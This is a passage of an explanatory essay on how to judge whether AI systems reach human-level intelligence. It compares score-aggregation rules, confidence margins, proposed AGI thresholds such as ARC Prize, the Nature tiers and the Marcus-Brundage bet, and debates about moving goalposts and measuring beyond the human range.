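| Minimum | 0% | 30% | Nothing can make up for the weakest ability |
| Domains at half marks or better | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Only the halfway mark matters, so a 4 is as bad as a 0 |
| Fourati's score | 24% | about 55% | Deep weaknesses count heavily, but the other scores still count |

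The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it zero. The same improvement in memory adds 3 points to the average and 54 to the geometric mean, but does not change the count of domains.

Fourati argues that averaging overstates progress because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting memory. His score combines a whole family of means:

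*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls further, the weakest scores count more and more. Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

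The formula does not work with zeros when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's geometric mean then becomes 16% instead of 0%. One hundredth would have given 39%, and one trillionth 4%. No experiment can show which replacement value is right. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human proficiency are different quantities.

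The results of the strict rules also depend on how finely the designer divides the abilities. GPT-5's score of 7 for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction, and zero for adapting to an unstated rule. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of these parts would be 19% instead of 70%. A longer list of abilities makes a zero more likely, for people as well as machines. A tone-deaf adult might score zero for musical judgment, and the minimum rule would then give her zero for general intelligence.

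A system's strengths often cannot make up for its weaknesses within a single task, as in the ADeLe example of a system that failed because one of its four abilities was too low. But they can make up for them across many tasks. Suppose that 30% of the tasks in an office require long-term memory, and that a system with none can do all the others. It will do 70% of the work, which could not be predicted by averaging its scores across ten equally weighted domains or by taking its lowest score, zero. A designer who wants a single number to support a claim about work should therefore estimate how often the work requires each ability. To support a claim that a system thinks as broadly as a person, the designer should instead report the scores separately and set a minimum for each.

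### How close is close enough

Even a test of one ability needs a decision rule. In the example of the coffee-making robot, the robot succeeded in 91 kitchens out of 100 and the ten-year-olds succeeded in 95. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 11 points worse for the robot to 3 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the robot is as good as the children, because the same results would be unsurprising if it were really 10 points worse.

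The examiner should decide beforehand how large a shortfall still counts as human level, then require evidence that the real shortfall is smaller. If the limit is 10 points, the robot narrowly fails. If the robot and the children kept the same success rates over 1,000 kitchens each, the interval for the shortfall would run from about 2 to 6 points, and the robot would pass even though it was clearly worse than the children. The examiner should therefore report the limit along with the verdict.

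Requiring a pass on every ability makes wrongly failing a machine more likely. If a machine that deserves to pass has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only 35% of the time.

### Five proposed thresholds

Researchers have proposed very different thresholds. Levels of AGI, published in 2023 by Morris and others at Google DeepMind, ranks AI systems by the human percentile they match. Burnell and colleagues compare a machine with people on each of ten faculties. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego described three tiers of evidence in a *Nature* comment in February 2026. ARC Prize bases its rule on the search for tasks that AI fails. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks for a bet.

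| Proposal | Threshold | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and beating everyone | Far above "Competent" at some tasks; the overall level depends on the weakest abilities |
| Ten faculties | Above the median of educated adults on every one | Undecided without scores for all ten |
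| Tiers in *Nature* | Ordinary conversation, then expert performance, then revolutionary discoveries | First two reached, according to Chen and colleagues; mathematical results since then support the third |
| ARC Prize | Nobody can find problems that people can solve and AI cannot | ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten tasks | None completed as far as Marcus knew in September |

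The same machine could pass some of these standards and fail others. The second is stricter than it looks, because few people are above the median on every ability. An examiner who wants to know whether a machine matches a typical adult should set the minimum for each ability below the median.

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests and found that nobody had evaluated it directly on some of them. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also listed OpenAI's own figures for Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. Without human scores, these percentages do not show where Astra is above or below people. But they suggest that its abilities are very uneven, since few people who can use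 a computer could solve even one of the mathematics problems.

Consultants were less cautious. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concluded that Astra met the firm's own definition of "competent AGI".

#### Searching for a task that defeats the machine

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the foundation uses an observational definition, under which AGI exists once we can no longer come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot. This avoids the problem of totaling, because the designer doesn't need a list of abilities or weights. It also tests the floor directly, since one clear failure is enough to show that the machine has not passed.

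Passing is harder to establish. If a machine succeeded at all 300 tasks drawn at random from everything people can do, examiners could be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of such tasks. But test designers look for failures instead of drawing tasks at random, and they may find one that hardly ever matters. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would be very surprised if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but people also fail at trivial things, as optical illusions show.

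The rule would be more useful if it specified how to search for tasks the machine fails. For example, organizers could give a hundred designers six months to find tasks that most adults solve and the machine fails, with a prize for each one. The organizers would have to say in advance how many different failures would count against the machine, and how common the failed tasks must be in ordinary life.

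#### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Many adults can do four of the ten tasks: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Three require professional training: writing legal briefs without made-up cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

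A system that completes eight tasks must therefore succeed at one or more of the last three. An ordinary adult would complete about four and fail the test. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, a fair criticism if the test is meant to show that a machine thinks as well as a person. The list comes closer to testing whether one system can do the best work of many different people.

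*On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread, quotes Marcus's remark in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. That judgment already looked strict, because Astra had solved nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games and OpenAI had used it to turn a new proof into a form that a computer could check. However, the bet's tasks cover almost any video game and arbitrary proofs, so these successes do not show that either task has been completed.

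### The case that human level has been reached

Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. They then drop requirements that no person meets, such as perfection and mastery of every subject. They also don't require a machine to work like a brain or surpass people.

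According to Johnson, who summarized the comment for the University of California, their first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They concluded that leading language models had reached both. They also argued that we judge other people by their behavior alone, and credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models provide.

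People who argue that models have reached human-level intelligence have answers to many of the usual objections. Models need far more practice than children, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who reached it in a year. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence. Models wait for instructions, but an oracle that only answered questions would still be intelligent. Models state falsehoods confidently, but so do people with false memories.

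Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, then call it a human-centered bias to require tasks that involve a body. They would have to explain why controlling a body is not one of the "cognitive tasks" in their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, similarly criticizes them for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Will Conner suggested that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations, and that the authors assume the opposite without argument in their comparison with an oracle. The authors could meet the first two objections by defining their terms more carefully, but Conner disagrees with them about which abilities belong on the list.

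Tim Maudlin, like Ned Block, argues that behavior alone cannot prove intelligence, because a table of stored replies could produce the same behavior. When we judge a person, we also know that the answers come from an ordinary human brain. Maudlin compares this to recognizing fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is enough until we learn that people have been making convincing fakes. When another reader asked whether any performance, however good, could convince him by itself, he said no.

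If "human-level" means doing as well as people by any method, the table of replies is not a counterexample, because a table that worked would qualify. But Maudlin's point about background knowledge weakens the argument in *Nature*. We can credit a stranger with general intelligence after a short conversation because we know which abilities occur together in people. A student who wins an olympiad medal, for example, will almost certainly remember tomorrow that she won it. We need more evidence from a machine because we can't assume this of it, not because we are prejudiced.

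The three tiers also record only successes. GPT-5 could hold a conversation and solve advanced problems while scoring zero for storing new memories, and more medals would not have revealed this gap. The chess example does not address it either, because it concerns how long a skill took to learn, not whether a system can still learn a new one on the job. Chen and colleagues make a good case that language models are intelligent across many subjects. To show that the models can do almost all cognitive tasks that people can, the team would also have to test the abilities that people take for granted.

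### Changing a test after a machine passes it

People who doubt that machines have reached human level are often accused of moving the goalposts. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarizes Béchard's argument that someone from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, and notes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test received little news coverage. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after every advance, while the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

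Revising a test can be a reasonable response to new evidence. Many people once thought that world-class chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory showed that they were wrong. But if critics conclude after every success that the task didn't require intelligence, no result could ever show that machines have reached human level.

An examiner who wants to replace a test after a machine passes it needs other evidence that the test was inadequate. A large drop in the machine's score on new questions of the same difficulty would count, as would failure in a control condition. It also helps if the examiner stated the test's limits beforehand. The replacement should measure the ability named in the original claim, and the people who served as the standard should still be able to pass it. If most of them fail, the examiner has raised the standard above human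 level. The examiner should also acknowledge the old result. A machine that passed a test of learning simple games has shown that it can learn simple games, even if this turns out to be weaker evidence of human-level intelligence than people had hoped.

ARC Prize meets most of these conditions. It tests every version on members of the public, and it stated the limits of ARC-AGI-3 at launch. It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI and expects to replace each version as AI improves. That is a sensible way to study what machines still lack, but it means that passing any single version can't establish that a machine has reached human level. The series could end only if the designers looked for another gap and found none.

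Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but when Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus pointed to the ten tasks instead. However, he had agreed to those tasks about ten months before the definition appeared, which weakens the accusation. He did choose the harder of his two standards, and he should say which one he takes to define AGI. The choice has not changed the verdict so far, since no published score shows that Astra meets the easier standard.

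Companies can also lower the standard by building a system first and then choosing a definition that it satisfies. The best protection against both kinds of change is a written agreement between people who expect different results. The Marcus-Brundage bet is a good model, whatever the faults of its tasks. The two men agreed three years in advance on the tasks, the number required, and a deadline of the end of 2027.

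### Measuring above the human range

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". A scale based on people stops being useful not far above that level. If a machine beats all 1,000 adults in a sample, its percentile is the same whether it was slightly better than the best of them or a hundred times better. Morris and colleagues' capped scores have the same limit, because a system above the cap on every task would get a *J* of 0, however uneven its abilities were. Removing the cap does not always help, because the formula divides by the human standard deviation, which is zero if nobody can do the task at all.

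Answer keys can fail too. If experts wrote the key, a machine that is right where the experts are wrong will lose marks.

An alternative is to define difficulty by a property of the task, such as the size of a maze or the number of digits in a multiplication. An early example, cited in the AGI Society's comparison, is José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments for systems of any speed or level of intelligence. Such a scale has no upper limit, but a higher level of difficulty may only mean more of the same work. Multiplying 50-digit numbers requires more time and care than multiplying 10-digit ones, but no deeper understanding.

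Contests provide a scale without anyone having to rate the difficulty. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, where a win is 1 and a draw is 0.5. An advantage of 400 points gives 0.91. If one program scores 0.91 against the best human player and a second program scores 0.91 against the first, the second is about 800 points above the human, although the two have never met. Programs can extend the scale in this way long after people have stopped being useful opponents. The rating applies only to that game, though, and says nothing about generality. Forecasting contests share some of these advantages, and they have another: later events decide who was right, so no expert has to know the answer beforehand.

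Unsolved problems can test abilities beyond those of any human sample. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and was proved with AI in November 2026. No model could have memorized the proof, because mathematicians had never found one. In September, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalize and verify it. The AGI Society points out that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system can be credited with all of them, so the discovery is not evidence that Astra could have made it itself.

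These achievements are extraordinary, but they are hard to use as measurements. Each problem can be used only once, and nobody knows how difficult it was until someone has solved it. The public also hears more about successes than failures, so it may not be able to distinguish a system that solves one famous problem out of 5 attempts from one that solves one out of 1,000. Developers could make the results easier to interpret by publishing a list of problems in advance and reporting every attempt. Even then, the list would cover only questions whose answers can be checked. A machine could reach the highest tier in the *Nature* comment through mathematics alone while its floor remained below that of an ordinary adult.

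*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is meant to cover more of science. The benchmark is named after artificial superintelligence and contains 60 research projects from 11 fields, including medicine, astronomy and robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on it, or more than 500 per project. Each project comes in four versions with the same data and scoring but different amounts of help. The table shows the average results for 18 combinations of model and harness, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the top scorer without help.

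| What the system receives | Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| The method, without the detailed steps | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Only the goal and the data | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| The goal, the data and irrelevant information | 27.0 | 50.4 |

The average fell by almost 22 points when the systems no longer had the detailed steps, but by only 2.5 more when they also had to choose the method. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is turning a method into a working procedure. These results do not include GPT-6 Astra, so testing newer models on the benchmark could show whether they depend less on human guidance.

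A perfect score on ASI-Bench would show that a machine can independently do research that people have already done, because the projects come from existing scientific sources and have reference solutions. The benchmark therefore does not yet measure superintelligence, despite its name. To test for more than that, examiners would need projects whose results nobody knows yet, such as predicting the properties of a new material before a laboratory makes it.
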